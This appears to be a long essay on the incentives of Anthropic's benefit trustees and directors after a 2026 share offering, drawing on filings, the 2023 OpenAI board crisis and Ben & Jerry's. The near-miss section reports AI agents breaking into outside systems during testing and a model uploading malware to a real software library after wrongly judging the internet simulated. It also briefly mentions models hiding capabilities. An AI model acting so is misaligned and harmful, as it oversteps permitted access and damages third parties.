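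Stockholders elect the other three directors, and the founders control that vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders who agree can therefore choose these three directors. The ordinary stockholders, including everyone who bought shares in November, have the other 49.9 per cent.

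In loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a writer on the forum LessWrong set out who held each seat on 7 October, shortly before the offering:

| Director | Elected by |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust (inferred by elimination) |
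| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust |

Jay Kreps left the board in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and five months later the trustees had not filled his seat. The trust's choices then held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie except in votes where he had a conflict of interest, which presumably would have included a vote on his own job. On other questions, he, his sister and Razavi could together have prevailed over the trust's three directors. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, and the trustees could have secured that majority by filling the vacant seat.

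Because a single holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which companies normally reserve for outside directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust. If a dangerous failure occurred, outsiders would know which two directors had been responsible for overseeing that risk, just as they know who sits on an audit committee.

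### Who can overrule the trustees

The trustees' power has limits that outsiders could not see clearly for three years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a failsafe under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The article did not give the percentages, and Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement.

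As loops reads the charter, stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the trust without that consent had to be in the then unpublished agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with the registration statement on 26 October, along with one governing the founders' company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists both among the 33 exhibits.

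In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they hold their special share. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits, and which they lose if they go to work for a rival. On this reading, the trustees can resist the founders or the employees, but not both at once. A trustee who wanted to stop something profitable would therefore need the founders or the employees to accept the decision, and the employees own stock in the company too.

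Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and the directors divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make it harder for outside investors to replace a board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. If the trust's share ever ended, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

Other critics complain that the trust and the founders together leave public shareholders little say, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. They fear that the trustees will give too little weight to profit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and doubts that the trustees will give enough weight to danger.

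### Terms, pay and protection of the trustees

Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect one another. A trustee who wants to stay must therefore satisfy at most four colleagues each year. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

Trustees may not hold equity in Anthropic, but they do receive money. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, gets a fixed annual fee for that work, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

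Outsiders learn little about what any one trustee has done. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees as a body. Their most visible decisions are the directors they appoint, but outsiders don't know how each trustee voted or which candidates they rejected. Under the charter in force in October, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice lets trustees use their influence over directors before the company acts.

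Few people could sue a trustee for doing the job badly. The company's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of it for long enough, to enforce the trust. They did not mention the public, although the trust exists partly for the public's benefit. Because the right to sue belongs to the company and its investors, a suit is more likely to accuse trustees of neglecting profit than of ignoring danger.

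Delaware law also allows a trust agreement to free trustees from damages for anything short of wilful misconduct and to promise to cover their costs within the same limit. An exculpation clause in a corporate charter can't go as far. Anthropic's trustees have as much of this protection as their trust agreement gives them.

### Pay and protection of the directors they elect

Anthropic had no formal policy on paying outside directors until September 2026. Under the new policy, a director who isn't an employee receives $100,000 a year in cash, another $30,000 for chairing a committee, and stock worth $325,000 a year, starting with the annual meeting in 2027. Stock makes up about three-quarters of the basic package, compared with a typical share of about 60 per cent at large US companies in 2016.

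The table compares these directors with the trust's chair and Dario Amodei. It values stock at the offering price of $83. Amodei's total includes certain stock options.

| | Chair of the trust | Director elected by the trust | Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in Anthropic | None | $325,000 a year from 2027 | About 245 million shares, worth $20.4 billion |
| Loss if the shares fall 10 per cent | Nothing | $32,500 for each year's award | About $2 billion |
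| Who decides on another term | The other trustees | The trust | The founders, through Founder LLC |

Amodei's loss would be smaller in practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would leave him about $4 billion.

Anthropic is so large that a director's stock loses very little for each dollar the company loses. If the company lost $1 billion of its $1.1 trillion value, a director holding one year's award would lose about $300. That is 0.03 cents for every $1,000 the company lost, against the 11 cents that Yermack estimated for all of a Fortune 500 director's incentives together. The stock matters more in relative terms, since a collapse of the company would wipe out the whole award. A director whom the trust dropped would lose $425,000 a year. Directors therefore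 have more money at stake in pleasing the trustees than in avoiding an ordinary fall in the share price.

It isn't clear how much board fees matter to the present directors. Hastings is a billionaire, and Narasimhan runs Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. In announcing Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic cited his experience of developing more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. A public failure at Anthropic might damage his standing at Novartis, and that standing is worth far more to him than a board fee.

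Directors have the usual protections, including an indemnification agreement filed as an exhibit to the registration statement. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations also protects them by limiting who can sue over how they balanced the three interests. Only stockholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Before the listing, only very large investors could have reached the threshold, but now a moderately wealthy person can.

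Winning damages is harder. Under the same statute, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. An exculpation clause therefore covers the failure. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A stockholder might persuade a court to order the board to reconsider, but would collect nothing from the directors.

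The share offering created one new risk for directors, a claim under section 11 of the Securities Act, the kind that cost WorldCom's directors their own money. Buyers can recover no more than they paid, which was $81.3 billion in total. Anthropic's registration statement covers risks that are hard to describe accurately, including the behaviour of its own models. If investors later proved that Anthropic had concealed something important in it, everyone who was a director at the time of the filing would be a potential defendant.

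Section 11 does not list people who merely elect directors, as the trustees do. But another section of the Act extends liability to anyone who controls a liable person and had reason to know the facts. Investors could argue that a trust that elects most of the board controls the company. Nasdaq's "controlled company" label would help their argument but not settle the question, because Nasdaq uses a different test.

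Directors would normally have to pay liability claims themselves only if the company and its insurers could not. On 30 September Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering then added to that. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. These obligations could leave it short of money if its revenue stopped growing, but at the end of 2026 it was far from insolvent.

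### What the trustees did next

Nine people, all with established careers elsewhere, have served on the trust since Anthropic announced it in 2023. In late October 2026, the trustees were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was empty.

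None of the four obviously needs another appointment. Bernanke won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022 and was 72 when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July. In Holmström's model, someone with such a long record and so few working years left has almost no career incentive. Fontaine and Shah run organizations that depend on the goodwill of donors and governments, so they have more to lose from a scandal.

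Five trustees have left:

| Former trustee | Left | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | December 2023 | Stayed on as head of RAND, a research organization |
| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | Became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Zach Robinson | By October 2026 | Not a post at Anthropic |
| Kanika Bahl | By October 2026 | Not a post at Anthropic |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | August 2026 | Became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |

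Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's work on policy, and Christiano left for the government post. Robinson and Bahl had both run nonprofit organizations. There are too few cases to tell whether a seat on the trust reliably leads to another position. They show only that a trustee can move to a public agency that oversees AI or to the company itself.

Cuéllar's move is the more unusual of these. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026. He joined the trust in January and left after about seven months. He now manages relations with governments and reports to Daniela Amodei. As a trustee, he shared the power to elect most of the board that oversees her. While Cuéllar was a member, the trust appointed Narasimhan, who now chairs the committee that oversees executives' pay.

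A company spokesperson told Reuters, in a report that Business Standard published, that the company wanted a consensus builder with wide experience of government and expertise in AI. Cuéllar said in a statement that policymakers had recognized an "inflection point" in AI's development. The report quoted praise for the appointment from his friend Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, but it quoted no critics. Cuéllar's qualifications fit the job well, and nothing in the public record suggests that he had it in mind while he was a trustee.

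The move still adds a motive that trustees didn't obviously have before. Few outside directors get private business from their companies, and an executive post at Anthropic is worth far more than a consulting contract. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has a salary of $1.25 million. The stock units and options Anthropic granted him in February 2026 were worth about $228 million at the offering price, if he stays long enough to receive them all. A head of global affairs who joined in August, after the company's value had risen, would probably get much less, but even a hundredth of Rao's award would be several times what a director of a large company earns in a year.

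Cuéllar's case shows that the ban on trustees holding equity while they serve does not stop them from taking a job with the company afterwards. Later trustees now know that they could get such an offer. It would come from the managers whom the trust's directors oversee, and those managers have more reason to make it to someone they have found easy to work with.

### OpenAI's board since 2023

In November 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, four of the board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four were outside directors with no stock, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist.

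After Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees were about to sell some of their stock in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had financial reasons as well as loyalty to object. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors had agreed to leave the board.

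| Director who voted to dismiss Altman | Seat | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Lost | Stayed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and became its interim head in 2025 |
| Tasha McCauley | Lost | Argued publicly, with Toner, that governments should regulate AI companies |
| Ilya Sutskever | Lost | Left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025 |
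| Adam D'Angelo | Kept | Continued to run the website Quora |

The decision had different consequences for the four directors. Toner and McCauley lost their influence over OpenAI, but Toner's main career advanced. Sutskever's scientific reputation was strong enough that investors put billions into his new company. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, so the case does not clearly show directors losing seats for caution about AI.

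The new board began with D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers resigned in November 2025, after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure shows that a director of an AI developer can quickly lose their seat over a damaged reputation, although in his case the damage was unrelated to his oversight of the company.

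When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Like Danish industrial foundations, the foundation owns a large stake in the company it controls, while Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do not personally own any of its stake.

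Altman received no stock in the reorganization, and OpenAI had said before it that its independent directors held no equity either. As a private company at the time, OpenAI did not have to disclose whether it had since begun to pay them in stock. Almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's, which makes the two bodies much less separate than Anthropic's trust and board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee. He sat only on the foundation's board but could observe the company's meetings. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year.

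### Lawsuits and insurance over AI

In July 2026, it became public that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computer systems. No director or trustee of either company appears to have lost a seat or faced a personal lawsuit over these incidents. The two known departures at Anthropic that year had other explanations, since Kreps resigned in May, before the incidents became public, and Cuéllar left for a job at the company.

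Advocacy organizations have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) names the companies as defendants and mentions no claim against a director. Someone who sues over harm to the public has good reason to sue the company, which has far more money than its directors and is directly responsible for its products. A claim against directors would more likely come from stockholders after such a suit had cost the company money, much as Meta's investors sued over its privacy violations.

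In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance policies that removes cover for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Many American insurers could adopt new standard exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, but these are less relevant to directors because they apply to general liability policies, which cover a company against claims for injury and damage.

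These forms show that insurers can now exclude AI from directors' policies, but not how many have done so. Companies, including AI developers, seldom publish the terms of these policies. Berkley's exclusion would make a policy almost worthless to an AI developer, since nearly every claim against its board would arise from AI. The developer would presumably pay more for a policy without the exclusion or look for another insurer.

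If a developer did accept the exclusion, its directors would be affected mainly in derivative suits, because the company can't pay those settlements for them.

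## Do these incentives suit people who weigh catastrophic AI risk?

The Standard reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of harm near the worse end of that range, for example from an epidemic that someone designs with a model's help, or from AI systems that people can no longer control. A trustee without stock might have to judge whether a new model makes such harm too likely, and then press the directors to hold it back. In ordinary companies, fear for one's reputation seems to work best when a failure is serious and outsiders can date it and trace it to a committee, as with false accounts, but most of these conditions are missing from catastrophic AI risk.

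### Years in which nothing happens

Observers judge a person by results, and in most years a rare disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a careless trustee lets the company run a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, a careful one would halve it, and observers initially think the trustee equally likely to be either. After three years without a disaster, they would put the chance that the trustee is careful at 50.4 per cent, and after ten years at 51.3 per cent. Careful work would hardly affect a trustee's reputation within a career, and Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time.

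Observers could judge conduct instead of results. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware court looked at whether the board had any regular way of hearing about food safety. Outsiders could similarly ask whether trustees met the company's safety staff, read the test results, and chose directors able to understand them. But people judged on procedure have a reason to produce a good paper trail, whether or not their judgement is good. Outsiders also learn little about what any one of Anthropic's trustees has done, which makes conduct hard to judge.

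### A loss with a ceiling

Reputation and liability penalties stop growing once a disaster is large enough. If a disaster that kills a thousand people ruins a trustee's reputation, one that kills a million can't damage it further. Damages are also limited because trustees cannot pay more than they have, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or criticize the trustees, so they would face no penalty.

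A trustee would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, and so has a personal reason to avoid one. Suppose a trustee would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of being killed. Approving a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is then as bad for the trustee as losing $100,000, even if no court or employer imposes a penalty. That is ten times the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk to a board seat worth $1 million. But fear of death gives the trustee no reason to prevent disasters that would happen only to other people, such as an epidemic on another continent, and no more reason to prevent the end of humanity than a deadly disaster in their own city.

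Directors without equity can lose only so much, however much harm a catastrophe does, and the same is true of shareholders and chief executives. This limit is a reason not to rely on anyone's self-interest to prevent one, and it applies no more to directors without stock than to anyone else.

### The price of stopping

Suppose one trustee's vote will decide whether a project goes ahead, and the trustee thinks the project has a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster. If disaster followed, observers would blame the trustee half the time. Stopping the project would certainly harm the trustee's reputation.

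Going ahead carries an expected loss of 0.5 per cent (1 per cent times one half) of what the trustee would lose if blamed. A purely self-interested trustee would therefore stop the project only if blame would hurt more than 200 times as much as stopping. If blame would destroy $5 million worth of future earnings and standing, that trustee would stop the project if stopping cost them less than $25,000 and let it continue if stopping cost more.

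| Chance of disaster | Chance of blame if it happens | How many times worse than stopping the blame must be |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 1% | 50% | 200 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 1% | None, because nobody survives | No amount is enough |

This calculation leaves out the harm to others, so the trustee needs the same factor of 200 whether the disaster would kill a hundred people or a hundred million. A larger disaster can change the result only by increasing the blame, which has an upper limit.

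Stopping a project causes losses that are certain and visible to everyone. Investors can count the lost revenue, and employees can leave. If the trustee's estimate is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that the project would have been harmless, and a rival that later releases something similar without trouble will make the halt look foolish. Even if the halt did prevent a disaster, there would be no evidence that the disaster was going to happen.

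The reaction to OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 shows how visible such harm can be. That weekend, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. They were worried that the board might act, and he told them that it couldn't happen.

But a trustee's personal calculation also leaves out what a needless halt would cost investors. If a halt cut Anthropic's value at the offering price by a tenth, investors would lose $110 billion, while the trustee would lose only as much as angry investors could damage their career. A trustee whose friends and colleagues applauded the halt might even gain from it, and would then have a selfish reason to stop projects that carried almost no risk.

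Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study "guardians", self-appointed people with the power to override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, as well as giving way to commercial pressure and doing too little, as critics usually expect.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed.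 Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value, more than all of Ben & Jerry's was worth, though the dispute may not explain the whole loss. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as the other such failure, because Altman returned within days and safety-minded researchers later left. That case is less clear, because the law firm that reviewed his dismissal did not attribute it to concerns about product safety. Two cases are too few to show how often guardians overreach. Fried had also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's episode does at least show that people can cause investors enormous losses for a cause, and that the certain downside of acting doesn't always deter them.

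### Who offers the next post

The career risk a trustee takes by deciding to stop depends on who judges the decision. Many of the best-paid jobs for people who understand AI are at AI developers, so a trustee who hopes for one has reason to seem cooperative. Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to an executive job at the company makes such hopes more plausible.

The people around someone can also affect what they believe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described echo chambers in Silicon Valley whose leaders sincerely think their work benefits humanity. She said someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Her remark concerned leaders, but trustees get much of their information from the same people.

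Outside the industry, though, public agencies, universities and charities may value a record of caution. Christiano left the trust for a government post in AI safety, and Toner's research career advanced after OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman. These are only two cases, and both people were already established specialists in the field. A trustee from another profession who becomes known mainly for halting a popular product may find that fewer people understand the reasons.

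### Whose fault it would be

After a disaster at Anthropic, the public could blame the executives who released the model, the directors who let them, or the trustees who chose most of those directors. The trustees vote their single share as a unit, so outsiders can't tell which of them was careless. If the public divided a fixed amount of blame evenly among five trustees and seven directors, each would bear a twelfth, and the factor of 200 in the stopping example would become 2,400.

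Herding could protect a trustee if several rival developers had released similar systems, because the trustee could plead that everyone had misjudged the danger. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because other companies would rush to take up any project the first ones abandoned. If a rival is 80 per cent likely to pick up the project and run the same 1 per cent risk, stopping lowers the overall chance of disaster only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

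Competition from a rival that would carry on should discourage a trustee who wants to prevent harm, or simply to survive, from stopping. It doesn't discourage a trustee with the more selfish motive of avoiding blame, who will look wise for having stopped if the rival causes the disaster.

Trustees may still find it hard to escape responsibility, because there are so few of them and preventing this kind of harm is a large part of why the trust exists, whereas an ordinary director could say that safety was somebody else's job. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, which would make it hard for trustees to claim ignorance. The studies of restatements offer some support, since audit committee members lost more seats than their colleagues when the error was large. But those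 members had direct access to the accounts, while trustees are further from any particular decision, which is likely to protect them.

### Why weak incentives might be better

A trustee has little selfish reason to stop a dangerous project, but the same facts leave little selfish reason to want it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* describes the trust's role as governance "rather than extracting profit".

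Suppose Anthropic took a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of adding a tenth to its $1.1 trillion value and a 1 per cent chance of destroying the company and doing $50 trillion of harm to other people. Counting everyone, the gamble would lose about $400 billion on average. Dario Amodei's shares, worth $20.4 billion at the offering price, would gain an average of $1.8 billion, or about $360 million if he gives away the 80 per cent that the founders have pledged. Trustees own no shares, so they would not receive this kind of gain.

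Even a little concern for others would outweigh these sums. A trustee who would lose $1 million in standing by stopping would still stop if avoiding $400,000 of harm to other people mattered as much to them as keeping $1 of their own. For Amodei, with $360 million at stake, avoiding roughly $1,100 of such harm would need to matter as much as keeping $1. Most people care about others more than either case requires, so plain selfishness may not be the main danger.

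Beliefs about the risk matter more. The gamble is worth taking for everyone collectively if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2 per cent, so anyone who persuades themselves that the chance is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent can approve it with a clear conscience. Someone with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to find the reassuring evidence convincing, while a trustee without stock is swayed only by the ordinary wish to get on with colleagues. Keeping stock away from trustees therefore protects their judgement, even though it gives them no reason to investigate harder.

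Members of a governing body can have a reason to favour profit even if none of them owns shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company, so each $1 billion fall in OpenAI's value reduces what the foundation can give away by about $260 million. Fried and Reiter suggest that this could make the foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit, because they choose which causes receive the money. Anthropic's trust has no such fund.

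### Names made elsewhere

Anthropic's trustees have reputations that don't depend on AI companies. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Neither needs a job from an AI developer, and both would be embarrassed to have played a part in a disaster. In China, the best-known independent directors voted against management most often.

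A famous director may hesitate to halt AI development, because a halt that looks foolish could damage their reputation, as a disaster could. Someone eminent in another field may also defer to the company's own experts. Bernanke, at least, didn't sound complacent when he joined Anthropic's trust. He said that AI's potential was enormous "and so is the range of outcomes", according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

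Paying directors a fixed fee and no stock may also attract the right people. Someone who mainly wants money will look elsewhere, which leaves those who believe in the trust's purpose and those who enjoy the prestige. If enough directors believe in the purpose, they could take catastrophic risk seriously even without an incentive to do so.

That depends on what the existing trustees, and the company they consult, look for in a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, welcomed Bernanke for his judgement about the effects of AI on workforces and economies. None of the four trustees in late October 2026 had come from AI safety research, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust is a body for good governance. A trustee can care deeply about honest management or fair labour markets without worrying much about a model that might help someone design a virus.

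A board's convictions also change as its members do. The first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had already served quietly on its board, and Fried and Reiter point out that nobody in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Nine people served on Anthropic's trust in its first three years or so, so the trust could become more or less cautious within a year or two.

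### Judging people by near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have become a disaster but didn't. If near misses are common enough, observers can learn who is careful without waiting for a catastrophe. The careless trustee in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. Suppose that trustee also has a 60 per cent chance of a near miss each year, and that care halves both chances. Three years without a near miss would then raise the probability that a trustee is careful from 50 to 84 per cent, while a near miss in each of the three years would lower it to 11 per cent. Three years without a disaster raised it by less than half a percentage point.

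Several incidents of this kind occurred in 2026. In one, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The library removed the malware within an hour, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded at a Harvard event that the model would not always follow the "constitution", the company's written principles for its behaviour. Observers could ask what the directors had known about the test arrangements and what they changed afterwards.

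There is no sign so far that any director or trustee has faced consequences, though only a few months have passed. Outsiders learned much of what they knew about the malware from Anthropic's own published report. If observers punished directors for every near miss, companies would have a reason to publish fewer of them, and a developer that hid its incidents would look safer than one that reported them. Near misses may also be a poor guide to a kind of disaster that has never happened. Observers can learn something about testing procedures from an hour of malware in a software library, but less about whether the trustees would recognize a model that was deliberately hiding what it could do.

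### Wanting to stop, and being able to

Much of what scholars and commentators have said about AI developers' trustees concerns whether they could stop a company if they tried, which is a different question from whether they would try.

Fried and Reiter argue that investors can reward directors according to profit, but that no company can build an incentive around benefiting humanity because that goal is too open-ended to measure. They call guardians "agents without principals". They also cite the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who argued in 2020 that directors favour shareholders because shareholders appoint them and because directors' pay often follows the share price. Neither reason applies to Anthropic's trustees, but that doesn't give them a reason to favour anyone else.

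In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Kreps says the test of Anthropic's commitment will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then, trustees who would give way may behave the same as those who would stand firm.

After the OpenAI crisis, Tallarita wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI developers need such large investments. In November 2026, he discussed Anthropic with the lawyer Kevin Frazier in the podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026). Their subjects included the choice of trustees with no financial interest and what could make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. Even a trustee with excellent motives can't make that commitment last alone if investors, suppliers of computing power, and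 employees can all withdraw what the company needs.

Other legal scholars, whose work Fried and Reiter summarise, agree that the pressure comes from outside the boardroom. A 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note called employees with stock "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir wrote in 2026 that directors whose job is to serve the public usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic".

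Critics of Anthropic's trust have focused on who can overrule it. An early post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, writing before the trust agreement was public, described the stockholders' power to change the trust as a "kill switch" and thought it made disasters like Ben & Jerry's less likely. In June, Gioino (2026) brought their argument to a wider audience in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. If Mowshowitz has read the October filing correctly, though, the founders and employees are best placed to overrule the trustees, not Wall Street.

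Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism. But investors would first have to recognize the danger. They might see a risk that trustees thought serious as an excuse for a needless halt, and if the trustees prevented the disaster, nobody could prove that the danger had been real.

The trustees' hold on the board is also uncertain. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the evidence as the share offering approached, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. According to HeadTopics, which uses AI to condense other outlets' reports, the trust can fill or vacate the seventh seat only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If that is right, the trustees can freely choose only three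 of the seven directors.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses the motives of the company's managers. He compares Amodei's list of costly decisions that Anthropic made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, with a critic's list that includes its retreat from a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. He accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had a substantial cost, but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Both lists are evidence about executives, and don't show what the trustees wanted or whether anyone asked them.

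He also reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic won't slow the development of its most powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, a trustee who wanted the company to stop alone would have to oppose its declared policy as well as its commercial interests.

Weak power can also distort trustees' incentives. If they expect to be overruled, those who care most about preventing harm have the least reason to order a halt. A trustee who mainly fears blame gains as much from a halt that the founders reverse as from one that lasts, provided the objection is on record, while one who mainly wants to prevent harm gains almost nothing from a reversed halt and still faces the personal consequences of ordering it. The Chinese directors who voted no were in a similar position, since dissent seldom stopped a proposal but did lower their own chance of a penalty.

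## What could strengthen the incentives of trustees without stock?

When a trustee expects the founders to reverse a halt, ordering one improves the trustee's reputation only if outsiders learn who objected and why. Publishing trustees' decisions would make their reputations depend more on their work. Other proposals would limit the jobs trustees can take after they leave, change how they get and keep their seats, give them more information, or hold back part of their pay.

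### Publishing what trustees decide

The closest test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of every meeting still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future meetings.

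*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what members said in the four years before this surprise with what they said in the four years after it. It counts words, questions and numbers, and uses a program that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. It also separates two parts of each meeting. In the first, after weeks of preparation, members describe the state of the economy. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

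The economy also changed between 1989 and 1997, so a simple comparison of the two periods would prove little, and Hansen and colleagues compared members within the same meeting. Observers know least about newcomers, so Holmström's model predicts that newcomers should react more strongly to publicity than veterans.

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers seemed to prepare more. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, they increased their use of numbers by about four per meeting, when the average had been about eight. They also covered a wider range of topics. In the discussion of interest rates, they became more cautious. They made fewer statements, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and used less of the language that usually went with opposing Greenspan.

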